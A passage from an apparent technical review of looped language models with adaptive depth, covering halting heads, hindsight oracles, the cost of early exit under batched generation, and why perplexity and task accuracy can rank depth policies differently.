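Wu, Heo and Tan also tried Graves's original method, which penalizes each step, at seven penalty strengths in the smallest model. With the two weakest penalties, nearly every token ran for about eight iterations, and with the three strongest, every token stopped after one iteration at almost any threshold. Depth varied noticeably between tokens only at the two middle strengths. In those models, the baseline had caught up by the time the average depth fell to about 6.5.

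### Splitting the lead

Tokens stopped after about three iterations with the per-iteration loss, β at 0.1 and a threshold of 30 percent. At these settings, the models with 140, 370 and 770 million parameters beat the baseline at the same average depth by 0.021, 0.022 and 0.025 BPB. Wu, Heo and Tan didn't train this version at 1.3 billion parameters.

To find the source of the lead, they compared the smallest halting model with several alternatives. It ran an average of 3.11 iterations.

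| Alternative at about the same depth | Loss above the halting model's (BPB) |
|---|---|
| Original baseline | 0.0205 |
| Halting model with its depths shuffled among tokens | 0.0083 |
| Baseline retrained at shallower depths | 0.0064 |
| Halting model at uniform depth | 0.0048 |
| Model trained to run exactly three iterations | 0.0040 |

The shuffle test, in the second row, raised BPB by 0.0083, or two fifths of the lead. There was an increase in all three training runs, and it hardly changed over twenty shuffles.

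The shuffle test shows that the head's choices carry information, but it overstates the benefit of varying depth instead of keeping it uniform. The halting model did about 0.0035 BPB better at uniform depth than with shuffled choices. Uneven depth was therefore harmful in itself, and good choices had to make up that loss before they produced a gain. The net gain over uniform depth was 0.0048 BPB, about a quarter of the lead. By the model's own depth curve, uniform depth would need about 3.8 iterations to match what the exit rule achieves with 3.11. The exit rule therefore uses roughly 19 percent fewer iterations, or 12 percent less layer computation once the groups that run only once are included.

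Choosing the right tokens mattered more when there was less computation to distribute. In the 770-million-parameter model, the gain over uniform depth was 0.003 BPB at an average of 3.7 iterations, 0.006 at 2.8 and 0.018 at 1.6.

The rest of the lead came from the halting model's better performance at few iterations, but much of that reflected a weak baseline. The original baseline ran for three or fewer iterations on only about 4 percent of its training sequences, so it was rarely trained at the depth used in the comparison. Wu, Heo and Tan retrained it with an average of four iterations instead of eight, which raised that share to 43 percent. The halting model's lead fell to 0.0064 BPB, about a third of the original. Three quarters of this smaller lead came from choosing tokens, and the remaining 0.0016 was about the size of the noise. At eight iterations, however, the retrained baseline's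 loss was 0.005 BPB higher than the original baseline's.

A stricter test compares the halting model with one trained to run every token for exactly three iterations. Wu, Heo and Tan conclude that the halting model doesn't beat this fixed-depth model. When both ran every token for three iterations, they were practically tied at the two larger sizes. When the halting model used its exit rule, it led by 0.0025 to 0.0040 BPB across the three sizes in the published figures, less than the 0.0045 BPB difference that a change of processor can cause. This small lead may be real, since it appears at all three sizes, but it comes from the scoring method that most favors the halting model.

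At its full depth of eight iterations, the 140-million-parameter halting model was also 0.011 BPB worse than a model trained for eight iterations. Its advantage is that it works at different depths, while a model trained for three iterations does poorly at other depths. Running such a model for four iterations raised its loss from 1.22 to 1.32 BPB. However, the retrained baseline also works at different depths and needs no halting head.

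### Which tokens received more iterations

Wu, Heo and Tan then recorded each token's loss at every depth and sorted the tokens into fifths by their loss after all eight iterations. The gain is how much the loss fell between the first iteration and the eighth, in nats per token.

| Fifth of tokens | Iterations, 140M | Gain, 140M | Iterations, 370M | Gain, 370M | Iterations, 770M | Gain, 770M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
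| Lowest loss | 2.28 | 0.06 | 2.06 | 0.01 | 2.03 | 0.01 |
| Second | 3.08 | 0.29 | 2.69 | 0.15 | 2.54 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 3.33 | 0.34 | 3.06 | 0.28 | 2.98 | 0.26 |
| Fourth | 3.40 | 0.24 | 3.11 | 0.20 | 3.06 | 0.21 |
| Highest loss | 3.48 | 0.12 | 3.21 | 0.09 | 3.16 | 0.09 |

The tokens with the highest loss received the most depth, but those in the middle fifth by loss gained about three times as much from it. A token's chosen depth had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.56 with its final loss, but only 0.21 to 0.23 with its gain from depth. Rare tokens also received more depth than common ones.

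This is surprising given the training loss. Adding the same amount to a token's loss at every depth doesn't change the best stopping probabilities, so the per-iteration loss rewards a head for tracking how much one more iteration would lower the token's loss, not how difficult the token is.

Part of the mismatch may come from sorting tokens by results that depend on which word actually came next. Suppose the model is equally unsure about two tokens, and more depth raises the probability of the most likely continuation for both. If one text continues as expected and the other with a rare word, the first token has a large gain, while the second has a high loss and little gain. No head could have told them apart beforehand, and this randomness also limits how closely even a perfect head's predictions could correlate with gain. Sorting tokens by the entropy of their predictions would be a fairer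 test of the head.

The table shows how an imperfect head can still save computation. The head cut depth the most for the easiest fifth of tokens, which had almost nothing to gain from extra depth. Stopping points were also reasonable on average. At 140 million parameters, tokens that stopped after three iterations had gained 0.028 nats from the third and would have gained only 0.011 from the next five combined.

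### Ouro's steeper depth curve

The same paper reports a far larger benefit from choosing tokens in the released Ouro model with 2.6 billion parameters. At a threshold of 5 percent, the model ran an average of 2.44 of its four iterations per token. Wu, Heo and Tan grouped the tokens by the iteration at which the head stopped them and measured each group's average loss, in nats, at every depth.

| Chosen iteration | Share of tokens | Loss after 1 | Loss after 2 | Loss after 3 | Loss after 4 |
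|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

The head stopped each group of tokens almost exactly when the improvement ended. For tokens that ran more than once, the last iteration lowered the loss by 1.1 to 1.7 nats, and another iteration would have lowered it by less than 0.05.

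With these choices, the model's loss was 1.271 BPB. Assigning depths of two and three without regard to the token, in proportions that give the same average, would result in a loss of 1.571 BPB. Choosing tokens therefore reduced the loss by 0.30 BPB, and the equivalent reduction for the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model was 0.28. The matching figure for the 140-million-parameter halting model is its 0.0048 BPB gain over uniform depth, since both compare the exit rule with ignoring the token at the same average depth. Shuffling Ouro's chosen depths would raise its loss even more, by about 0.40 BPB, based on the shares in the table and Ouro's loss at each depth.

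Most of the difference between the two models' gains comes from how steeply loss falls with depth. Running every token to full depth instead of allocating compute blindly would improve Ouro by 0.318 BPB and the small halting model by 0.009. If stopping early can't beat full depth, these are the largest gains possible from choosing the right tokens. Ouro's head achieved 94 percent of its maximum, and the small model's head achieved about 54 percent. The maximum gain therefore differed by a factor of about 36, while the share achieved differed by a factor of less than two.

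The two models differ much less in iterations saved than in BPB. Uniform depth would need about 3.8 iterations to match Ouro's loss at an average of 2.44 iterations, so Ouro saves about 35 percent, compared with 19 percent for the small model. A large difference in BPB can therefore correspond to a modest difference in computation when the depth curve is steep.

Ouro's head may also have achieved a larger share because its second training stage trained it directly on whether another iteration had lowered the loss. Wu, Heo and Tan didn't test this separately, and Popescu and colleagues found no advantage from using that training target in their arithmetic experiments. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they found Ouro's heads competitive with simple confidence rules but not always better.

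A steep loss curve can result from poor shallow iterations as well as from valuable deep ones. Wu, Heo and Tan trained two small baseline models to run up to 32 iterations. Between 12 and 32 iterations, the models' losses fell by 0.096 and 0.081 BPB, compared with 0.026 over the corresponding part of the eight-iteration baseline's curve. But at full depth they were only about 0.01 BPB better than that baseline, with four times as much computation in the loop. At eight iterations they were more than 0.4 BPB worse than a model trained for eight.

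Ouro shows signs of the same weakness. After one iteration, tokens in its largest group have an average loss of 7.2 nats, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 1,300. The head is then largely detecting predictions that aren't usable yet. The comparison with blind spending also used Ouro's own weights, which were trained with four iterations, rather than a model trained for two or three. It is unclear how much of the 0.30 BPB would remain against a strong uniform-depth baseline. In the small models, retraining the baseline removed about two thirds of the lead.

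The steepness of the curve may also depend on the text and the version of the model. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the Ouro models tuned for reasoning usually predicted prompt tokens best after one or two iterations. When predictions are best that early, a good exit rule could still help by avoiding harmful iterations, but using more iterations on selected tokens would help much less.

### A bound that needs no halting head

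Because a depth curve limits what good choices can gain, Wu, Heo and Tan propose measuring it before training a head. If B(n) is the baseline's loss at n iterations, T is the maximum depth and M is the loss of a model trained to run every token for T iterations, then

largest possible lead at n iterations = [B(n) − B(T)] + [B(T) − M]

The first bracket is the baseline's gain from running deeper. The second is how much better the baseline would be at full depth if it had been trained only at that depth.

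At 370 million parameters and three iterations, the two bracketed terms are 0.020 and 0.007 bits per byte (BPB), so no head should lead by more than about 0.03 BPB. The halting model led by 0.022 BPB. If the system generates 32 texts together, this limit falls to about 0.01 BPB, because a batch runs for longer than its average token.

The bound can show that a head isn't worth training, but not that one will work. The heads trained with the mixture loss had the same bound and ended up far behind the baseline. The bound also depends on the baseline. At 140 million parameters, replacing the original baseline with the retrained one lowers the bound from about 0.037 to 0.022 BPB. Because the bound measures the lead over a particular baseline, it includes any benefit from tolerance for shallow running, and choosing tokens may account for only part of it.

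The calculation assumes that stopping early can't give better predictions than running every token to full depth. That assumption fails if later iterations make some predictions worse and a policy can detect those cases.

### What a hindsight oracle can reach

The oracle in *Think-at-Hard* avoids such harmful iterations because it uses the correct next token to give a second pass only to tokens that the model first predicted wrongly. When the model generates answers to tasks, there is no correct next token to check against, so Fu and colleagues tested the oracle with the predictions of a larger model with 8 billion parameters instead. The table shows accuracy in percent for models with 1.7 billion parameters. The first three rows use a looped model trained by Ouro's method, and the last uses one trained specifically for selective second passes.

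| Model and policy | Next token | Competition math | Science questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro method, one pass | 73.1 | 38.1 | 56.0 | 39.6 |
| Ouro method, two passes | 79.7 | 40.6 | 60.0 | 40.9 |
| Ouro method, oracle | 81.8 | 47.9 | 62.0 | 43.3 |
| Selective training, oracle | 89.3 | 68.8 | 85.0 | 72.9 |

The last row is weaker evidence for choosing tokens well than it looks, because the oracle also gives the model information. On tasks, it reveals when a small model's prediction differs from a larger model's. The selective model can make particularly good use of this information because, in training, it ran a second pass only on tokens that an ordinary fine-tuned model had predicted wrongly. A second pass therefore usually meant that the first guess was wrong. The published accuracy figures imply that running the second pass on every token would turn about 42 percent of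 all predictions from right to wrong. The model seems to have learned to replace its first guess on the second pass, which helps only if something else identifies when that guess is wrong.

Most of the gain disappeared without the oracle. On 100 math problems, an ordinary model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 52 percent. A selective model solved 80 percent when the oracle chose the tokens and 54 percent when its own trained decider chose them. The oracle here used the predictions of a 32-billion-parameter model.

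The decider did better on a broader set of tests. At 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 47.5 percent for the ordinary model and 51.3 percent for the selective one, which ran a second pass on the roughly 7 percent of tokens the decider chose. When Fu and colleagues forced the selective model to stop after one pass, it still reached 49.6 percent. So 2.1 points of the 3.8-point gain came from the way the model was trained, and 1.7 came from the second passes. They didn't test the same number of second passes on random tokens, so we don't know how much of the 1.7 points came from choosing the right ones.

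A small oracle gap can also mislead, because it can mean either that a policy chooses well or that no available depth gives a good answer. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) measures the difference between an oracle's accuracy and a policy's on synthetic tasks. On a copying task with unfamiliar lengths, one policy came within 1.9 percentage points of the oracle but was only 41.3 percent accurate.

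Wei and colleagues found another reason for small oracle gains in ordinary layered models. In almost all of their models, the similarity between a token's state at a given layer and its final state varied little from token to token. If every token approaches its final state at about the same layer, choosing among tokens gains little.

### An oracle that no router could match

The most detailed comparison of oracles and routers comes from outside language modeling. In *Does Depth Survive Composition, and Can a Router Use It?*, Sivasankar (2026) studied world models, networks that predict how a simulated robot's state will change after each action so that a planner can compare actions without trying them. The networks had 12 blocks and could stop after any even-numbered block. Each forecast covered ten steps, with each prediction feeding into the next. Sivasankar trained eight copies of the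 network for each of nine control tasks.

The oracle used the true next state to pick the most accurate of the six exits at every step. Sivasankar compared it with mixtures of fixed depths and with schedules. A mixture runs some forecasts at one depth and the rest at another. A schedule sets a depth for each of the ten steps in advance and uses it for every forecast, regardless of the robot's state. The table gives each policy's error divided by the error of the best alternative with the same average computation, as a range over the nine tasks. A value below 1 means the policy had the lower error.

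| Policy | Compared with fixed-depth mixtures | Compared with the best schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | 0.63–0.90 | 0.72–0.92 |
| Router based on difficulty | 0.95–1.05 | – |
| Router trained to predict each exit's error | 0.88–1.03 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Router trained through the whole forecast | 1.01–1.21 | – |

The oracle beat every mixture and every schedule on all nine tasks. The router trained to predict each exit's error beat the mixtures on seven tasks but never beat the best schedule. It had apparently learned when in a forecast to spend more computation, which doesn't require knowing the current state. At a single step, it picked the best exit no more often than a rule that always picks the exit that is most often best. Without the comparison to schedules, its gain of up to 12 percent would have looked like evidence that it could recognize hard cases.

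The router based on difficulty failed because its estimates helped predict which steps were hard but not whether more blocks would help, a problem that also applies to language models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.12 to 0.67 with the full network's error. But on the three tasks where a shallower network was best, they had almost no correlation with the difference between the shallowest exit's error and the full network's.

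Sivasankar suggests that the oracle's advantage is mostly luck, since it can pick whichever of six imperfect predictions happens to be closest to the truth. The experiments don't rule out that a larger router, more training data or a different input would do better, and Sivasankar proposes trying disagreement between the exits as an input. The convergence rule that did better than a trained router in Logan's looped language model uses a similar signal.

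## What is saved when text is generated in batches

A halting head can lower the average number of iterations per token, but the cost of running a model depends on processor time. A service with many users generates their texts together in a batch. The processor time for a batch depends on how many iterations the batch runs and whether an iteration is faster when it has fewer tokens to process.

### Why fewer operations may not take less time

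A graphics processor (GPU) has to read a model's weights from memory before it can use them. The model processes hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens at once, so the GPU uses each weight many times per read and spends most of the time on arithmetic. During generation, each sequence contributes only one token per step, because the next token depends on the current one. Reading the weights then often takes longer than the arithmetic, which makes the step "memory-bound". Batching helps because the GPU can use each read of the weights for every sequence in the batch.

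Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, timed single iterations of looped models on an Nvidia H100 GPU. For B sequences with L tokens of context each, they fitted

time per iteration = δ + (γ + α · L) · B

Here δ is a fixed time, mainly for loading weights, γ is the arithmetic time per token, and α · L is the time to read one sequence's stored keys and values. The fixed part and the part that grows with the batch are equal at

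B* = δ / (γ + α · L)

For the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, δ was about 5.4 milliseconds, and B* was about 140 sequences with 128 tokens of context. These figures imply that an iteration takes about 6.6 milliseconds for 32 sequences and 6.0 for 16, so removing half the tokens saves only about 9 percent of the time. With 8,192 tokens of context, B* falls below ten because reading keys and values takes up most of the time, so removing tokens from a batch of 32 saves much more.

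### Waiting for the slowest token

In the simplest form of batching, all sequences move to their next token together, so a pass continues until its slowest token has stopped. Suppose a tenth of tokens need eight iterations and the rest need two. The average is 2.6. But if the tokens in a batch of B sequences are independent, the average batched-pass depth is

2 + 6 · (1 − 0.9ᴮ)

| Sequences in the batch | Chance that some token needs eight iterations | Average batched-pass depth |
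|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 34% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 57% | 5.4 |
| 32 | 96.6% | 7.8 |

Counting iterations per token suggests a saving of 68 percent compared with running eight iterations for every token, but generating text in batches of 32 saves less than 3 percent.

Trained heads usually choose less extreme depths. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan ran their halting models on 32 sequences at a time, generating one token per step after a 512-token prompt, and recorded the depth of every pass. The table also gives the models' lead over the original baseline.

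| Parameters | Expected depth | Realized depth | Batched-pass depth | Lead at realized depth (BPB) | Lead at batched-pass depth (BPB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 4.33 | 3.13 | 4.71 | 0.0182 | 0.0004 |
| 370 million | 4.07 | 2.84 | 4.40 | 0.0197 | 0.0010 |
| 770 million | 4.00 | 2.76 | 4.37 | 0.0224 | 0.0030 |

The halting models' predictions are almost as good as before, because stopped tokens keep running until the pass ends and so still supply keys and values. Their lead over the baseline shrinks because the baseline can now use more iterations for the same amount of computation. The two smaller halting models practically tie with the baseline. At 770 million parameters, the baseline would need about five iterations to match the halting model, so the halting model produces about 9 percent more tokens per second.

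The halting models lose even that advantage when compared with models trained for a fixed depth. An operator could run some passes on a model trained for three iterations and the rest on one trained for five, in proportions that give the same average depth. This requires storing two sets of weights, but the halting models did no better at any size. Stopping tokens earlier, after 1.6 to 1.9 iterations on average, didn't help either. A pass still ran 3.0 to 3.3 iterations, and the halting models did worse than the baseline by 0.002 to 0.005 BPB.

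Ouro loses most of its saving in the same way. At a threshold of 50 percent, the larger Ouro model's loss stays within 0.0005 BPB of its loss at full depth. Tokens average 3.55 of four iterations, but a 32-token pass averages 3.96, so the saving falls from 11 percent to 1 percent. At a threshold of 5 percent, tokens average 2.44 iterations and a 32-token pass averages 3.61, and the gain from choosing tokens well shrinks from 0.30 BPB to 0.012. In a pass over 2,048 tokens, as when reading a prompt, the exit rule does 0.016 BPB worse than uniform depth with the same compute.

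Waiting is a problem even when most tokens stop at the same iteration. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) found that about 80 percent of the tokens generated by Ouro's reasoning models stopped after two iterations at a threshold of 30 percent. If tokens in different sequences are independent, the chance that all 32 tokens in a batch stop after two iterations is less than 0.1 percent.

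### Measured speeds

Wu, Heo and Tan also timed their models, the 370-million-parameter model on an Nvidia H200 and the 770-million-parameter one on a newer B200. The table gives speeds relative to running every token for eight iterations. The last column shows how fast the same model would be if every token ran to the average depth.

| Parameters | Task | Sequences | Speed with exit rule | Speed at uniform depth |
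|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | Writing | 1 | 2.08× | 2.17× |
| 370 million | Writing | 32 | 1.62× | 2.25× |
| 370 million | Reading 2,048 tokens | 1 | 1.18× | 1.96× |
| 770 million | Writing | 1 | 2.24× | 2.35× |
| 770 million | Writing | 32 | 1.69× | 2.28× |
| 770 million | Reading 2,048 tokens each | 32 | 1.11× | 1.96× |

Even uniform depth gives less speed than the number of iterations suggests, because the first and last groups of layers run once whatever the depth. If f is the share of a full pass spent in the repeated layers, running t of eight iterations gives

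speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f · t/8)

With f at about 0.79 for writing, one iteration is only 3.2 times as fast as eight.

The exit rule comes close to the uniform-depth speed when the model generates a single sequence, because there is no other token to wait for. In that setting, the two larger halting models ran about as fast as the baseline at three iterations, and their loss was 0.013 to 0.017 BPB lower when they reused stopped tokens' keys and values. Adaptive depth may therefore suit a phone or laptop handling one conversation better than a busy server, although these models didn't beat one trained for a fixed depth.

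### Fixed shares and smaller batches

Mixture-of-Depths routes a fixed share of tokens through a layer, so during training every sequence takes the same amount of work and none has to wait for another. The fixed share helps less during generation, because each sequence contributes only one token at a time, and that token may or may not go through the layer. Suppose a layer processes an eighth of all tokens. With one sequence, the model can skip the layer seven times out of eight. With 32 independent sequences, the chance that no token uses the layer is 0.875³², or 1.4 percent, so the GPU has to read the layer's weights almost every time.

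Skipping parts of a layer has the same problem. In *Not All Loops Cost the Same*, Du, Cheng and colleagues (2026) limited each token to half the neurons in a looped model's feed-forward layers, and accuracy held up in some configurations. But different tokens used different neurons, so the tokens in a batch of 16 together used at least 99.8 percent of them.

Another approach is to gather the tokens that are still running into a smaller batch before each iteration. This works when arithmetic takes most of the time. In a test with 65,536 tokens per pass, Wu, Heo and Tan reached 91 to 99 percent of the throughput they would get by running every token to the average depth. But when they generated 32 sequences at a time, gathering was 13 to 16 percent slower than letting stopped tokens run on, because an iteration took about as long for a few tokens as for 32 and gathering added work. Better code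 could remove the added work, but the token that runs longest would still need the same number of iterations.

### Filling freed places

When a token stops, depth-wise batching gives its place to a token that is ready to start, which keeps the batch full. Looped models allow this because every iteration uses the same weights, so tokens at different iterations can be processed in the same pass.

Bae described the method in 2025 and estimated its benefit by simulation, using measured times per token and counting only the transformer layers. Bae and colleagues later measured throughput with Mixture-of-Recursions at up to 2.06 times that of a standard transformer. Part of that gain came from a larger batch, and they did not count the time spent reading prompts, scheduling, and storing keys and values.

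Schwethelm and colleagues built a complete system that includes this overhead. It keeps separate queues for new prompts, tokens entering the loop, tokens ready for another iteration, and tokens that have left the loop and need a final prediction. When a token leaves the loop, the system predicts the next token of that sequence and puts it in the freed place, while other sequences continue with their current tokens. The table shows a batch of 64 sequences passing through Ouro.

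| Iteration of the batch | Tokens running without refilling | Tokens running with refilling | Contents of the refilled batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 in their first iteration |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 64 in their second |
| 3 | 63 | 64 | 1 in its first, 63 in their third |
| 4 | 34 | 64 | 29 in their first, 1 in its second, 34 in their fourth |

Without refilling, the fourth iteration processes only 34 tokens but takes nearly as long as an iteration that processes 64, if the context is short. Refilling lets the GPU start 29 new tokens in that time.

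The system can't assemble the next batch until it has determined which tokens have stopped, and the GPU would sit idle in the meantime. To prevent this, Schwethelm and colleagues trained a halting head that decides one iteration ahead. It was about as accurate as Ouro's own head, but it requires every token to run at least two iterations. Performance was poor when a head set the depth before the loop began.

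They tested the system on short instructions, chat requests and long scientific articles. To estimate the largest possible speedup, they first compared the operations needed to write a token:

S = (F₀ + T · F) / (F₀ + d · F)

F₀ is the work outside the loop, F is the work of one iteration, T is the maximum number of iterations and d is the realized depth. Early exit applied only to writing, so if reading prompts takes a share α of the total time, the overall limit is

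1 / (α + (1 − α) / S)

If writing were 1.6 times as fast, the overall speedup would be 1.57 when reading takes 3.7 percent of the time, the lowest share in the tests, and 1.32 when it takes 36 percent, the highest.

Ouro produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as with standard batching at full depth, or 96 to 99 percent of the estimated limit. Huginn reached 1.30 to 1.37 times, or 83 to 96 percent of its limit, but did best without refilling, because half of its layers are outside the loop and running them often for a few tokens at a time takes too long. When requests arrived at random times, as they do from real users, the system could also handle more of them before a queue built up.

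Good scheduling software can therefore largely solve the waiting problem for looped models. But the Ouro speeds were measured on a system that stored only one set of keys and values per layer for each token, with each iteration overwriting the last. In a separate test at full depth, this storage method reduced Ouro's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 78 percent to 0.2 percent. The speed tests didn't reveal this loss because they used recorded stopping decisions and fixed output lengths. Keeping separate entries for each iteration and copying the last ones forward generally preserves accuracy, but it takes four times as much memory and adds copying time. Huginn's results aren't affected, since it worked slightly better with shared storage than with separate entries.

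Mishra and colleagues avoid the copying and the extra memory by pointing each missing entry to the stopped token's last computed entry. This reduced operations and key-value storage by up to 30 percent, with accuracy about the same as at full depth, and didn't require retraining Ouro. But slow scheduling can keep these savings from making generation faster. Wu, Heo and Tan note that at 32 sequences the method was slower than running every token for four iterations.

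### Shallow reading and shallow drafts

A model can also use one depth for reading a prompt and another for writing the answer. Du and colleagues run most prompt tokens for P iterations and answer tokens for S, where S is at least P. The last prompt token also gets S iterations, because the model predicts the first token of the answer from it. Long prompts go through the model in chunks, and the last token of each chunk gets S iterations too.

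After P iterations, almost all prompt tokens leave the loop together, and the system gathers the few that remain. The saving remains with batching because most tokens skip the later iterations together. It is especially large when prompts are long and answers are short. In one question-answering test, prompts averaged 796 tokens and answers about 4.7, so more than 99 percent of the layer computation went into processing the prompts.

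Huginn has four layers outside its loop and four inside, so a token uses 4 + 4k layers at k iterations. Processing the prompt with 16 iterations instead of 32 reduces the work per prompt token from 132 layers to 68, a factor of 1.94. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, throughput rose by a factor of 1.87 with almost no change in accuracy.

That comparison overstates the benefit, because Huginn met the same accuracy criterion with a uniform depth of 20 iterations for both reading and writing. Reading at 16 and writing at 32 gave 19 percent more throughput than that uniform setting. For a looped version of the open model OLMo 2, a uniform depth of four was the fastest setting that met the criterion, so separate depths brought no gain.

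The method also saved no time on math problems with longer answers. The number of layer computations fell by factors of 1.52 to 2.71, but the total time changed by no more than 2 percent. The method saved work in reading the prompt, which GPUs do quickly, while most of the time went into generating tokens one at a time.

Du and colleagues then varied the OLMo model's reading depth with demand, lowering it as requests waited longer. With 60 requests arriving per second, every answer began within a second and 37.3 percent were exactly right, compared with 36.4 percent at the best fixed depth that met the same time limit. Neither form of uneven computation requires the model to recognize difficult tokens.

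Shallow iterations can also save time without affecting the final predictions. *Closing the Loop* applies speculative decoding within one looped model, using the first iteration to draft four tokens and all four iterations to check them. The full model accepts 3.1 of the four on average. Generation was 1.65 times as fast for one sequence and 1.53 times as fast for eight, with practically no change in accuracy on math problems. The method saves time because generation is memory-bound, so checking several tokens at once takes little longer than processing one. No keys or values are missing, because every token the method keeps has gone through all four iterations.

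### What a cost report should contain

Wu, Heo and Tan recommend reporting the expected, realized and batched-pass depths together with the stopping threshold and batch size, and explaining how the system fills in missing keys and values. The hardware and the cost of deciding when to stop matter too. Their results for the 370-million-parameter model provide most of what a reader would need:

| Item | Example |
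|---|---|
| Exit rule | Stop at 30 percent cumulative halting probability |
| Expected depth | 4.07 of 8 iterations |
| Realized depth | 2.84 |
| Batched-pass depth | 4.40 |
| Batch and context | 32 sequences after a 512-token prompt |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H200 |
| Measured speed | 1.62 times that of eight iterations |
| Cost of deciding | About 0.1 percent of the time at 32 sequences |
| Missing keys and values | None, because stopped tokens run until the pass ends |
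| Loss at equal batched-pass depth | 0.0010 BPB below the baseline |

Several of these entries change with the batch size. With one sequence, the exit rule adds 3 to 8 percent to the running time, and stopped tokens leave gaps that the system has to fill. A report should give the time spent on reading and writing separately, since a policy may speed up only one of them. It should also give the source of any speedup, because a gain like TIDE's can come from faster code rather than skipped layers.

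The right comparison depends on how the system handles stopped tokens. If stopped tokens wait for the slowest one, the baseline should run at the batched-pass depth. If other tokens take their places, the realized depth is fairer, but only a timing on the same hardware includes the time spent on scheduling. Schwethelm and colleagues timed Ouro only against a full-depth baseline. Their timings imply that generating text at a uniform depth of three instead of four would be about a third faster, without a halting head or special scheduling. That is close to the low end of the 1.32- to 1.53-fold speedup they achieved, so the advantage over a good shallower model could be small.

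## Why perplexity and task accuracy can rank policies differently

Most of the comparisons so far measure quality by loss, perplexity or BPB, all of which average over every token in a text. A user usually cares whether the answer is right, and that may depend on only a few tokens.

### A few decisive tokens

Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution to a math problem, and the answer is right only if ten particular tokens are right. At each of the ten, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99. A policy that saves computation lowers this to 0.95 and leaves the other 190 tokens unchanged. The average loss rises by

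(10 / 200) · ln(0.99 / 0.95) = 0.002 nats per token

If the model samples each token from its probabilities and the ten choices are independent, lowering the probability of each right choice from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the chance of getting all ten right from 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 to 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. At 4.2 bytes per token, the loss rises by about 0.0007 BPB. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* reports that changing only the processor could shift the loss by six times as much.

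Suppose a second policy does not affect the ten decisive tokens but changes the model's wording. At 50 of the other tokens, the reference solution has a word such as "so" where "therefore" would do just as well, and the policy lowers the probability of the reference's word from 0.5 to 0.4. The average loss rises by (50 / 200) · ln(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.056 nats per token, 27 times as much as under the first policy, but the chance of a right answer is still 0.90. Perplexity therefore ranks the first policy above the second, even though the second is more accurate.

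The example assumes that the model samples its tokens. A model that always picks its most probable token still picks the right one when that token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.95, and makes an error only where another token becomes more probable. A model may also correct an error later in the solution.

Decisive tokens seem to be rare in real reasoning. Fu, Ge and colleagues compared a small and a large reasoning model and found that, in mathematics, the small model's choice would have changed the meaning at only 2.8 percent of tokens. The small model was usually less certain at those tokens. A rule that stops computation only when the model is confident should therefore continue for most of them, but the few it misses can still make an answer wrong.

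### High token agreement and wrong answers

In Kaplan's tests, early exit ruined most of one model's arithmetic answers, even though 87 percent of its early predictions were acceptable. Two other models also lost many correct answers. The table shows how many of the 60 problems each model solved at full depth and when it could stop halfway through its layers.

| Model | Full depth | Early exit, threshold 0.7 | Early exit, threshold 0.85 |
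|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

Kaplan's explanation is that perhaps five of the roughly 200 tokens in a solution contain the answer, so errors in those five barely affect an average over all tokens. Raising the threshold helped the two larger models but not the smallest one.

Decisive tokens don't explain all of the damage, though. In one solution, the 7-billion-parameter model introduced a figure of 1,000 miles that wasn't in the question and then started repeating itself. Measured with the full model, its arithmetic solutions at a threshold of 0.7 had a perplexity of 3.55, compared with 1.33 for the full model's own text. This is a large increase in average loss, almost 1 nat per token. Perplexity was misleading mainly for comparing kinds of text. At the stricter threshold, arithmetic had the lowest perplexity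 of the seven kinds tested, although the model got 26 of the 60 answers wrong.

*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for errors in the stored keys and values of Ouro and Huginn. A smaller next-token KL divergence didn't guarantee better task accuracy.

### Setting the depth for one kind of prompt

Kaplan ran these tests as part of a September 2026 study of whether an operator can save computation by knowing what users will ask. A customer-service assistant, for example, mostly receives complaints and questions about orders. The operator collects at least 60 typical prompts and finds the lowest confidence threshold at which 90 percent of early predictions are acceptable. An operator who doesn't know what to expect has to use the highest threshold that any kind of text requires.

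The table shows the effect for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The common threshold is 0.98, which is what explanations in Chinese require.

| Kind of text | Its own threshold | Tokens exiting early, common threshold | Tokens exiting early, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.30 | 50% | 96% |
| Extracting facts | 0.62 | 30% | 67% |
| Customer service | 0.70 | 22% | 57% |
| Explanations | 0.89 | 9% | 22% |
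| Explanations in a fixed format | 0.91 | 8% | 19% |
| Python code | 0.93 | 18% | 29% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 8% | 8% |

Across three models, separate thresholds raised the share of early exits by up to 59 percentage points. Fitting a separate decoding matrix to each kind of text added only about two points. On a laptop generating one text at a time, the 7-billion-parameter model ran 1.12 to 1.35 times as fast when Kaplan imposed early-exit rates of 26 to 60 percent.

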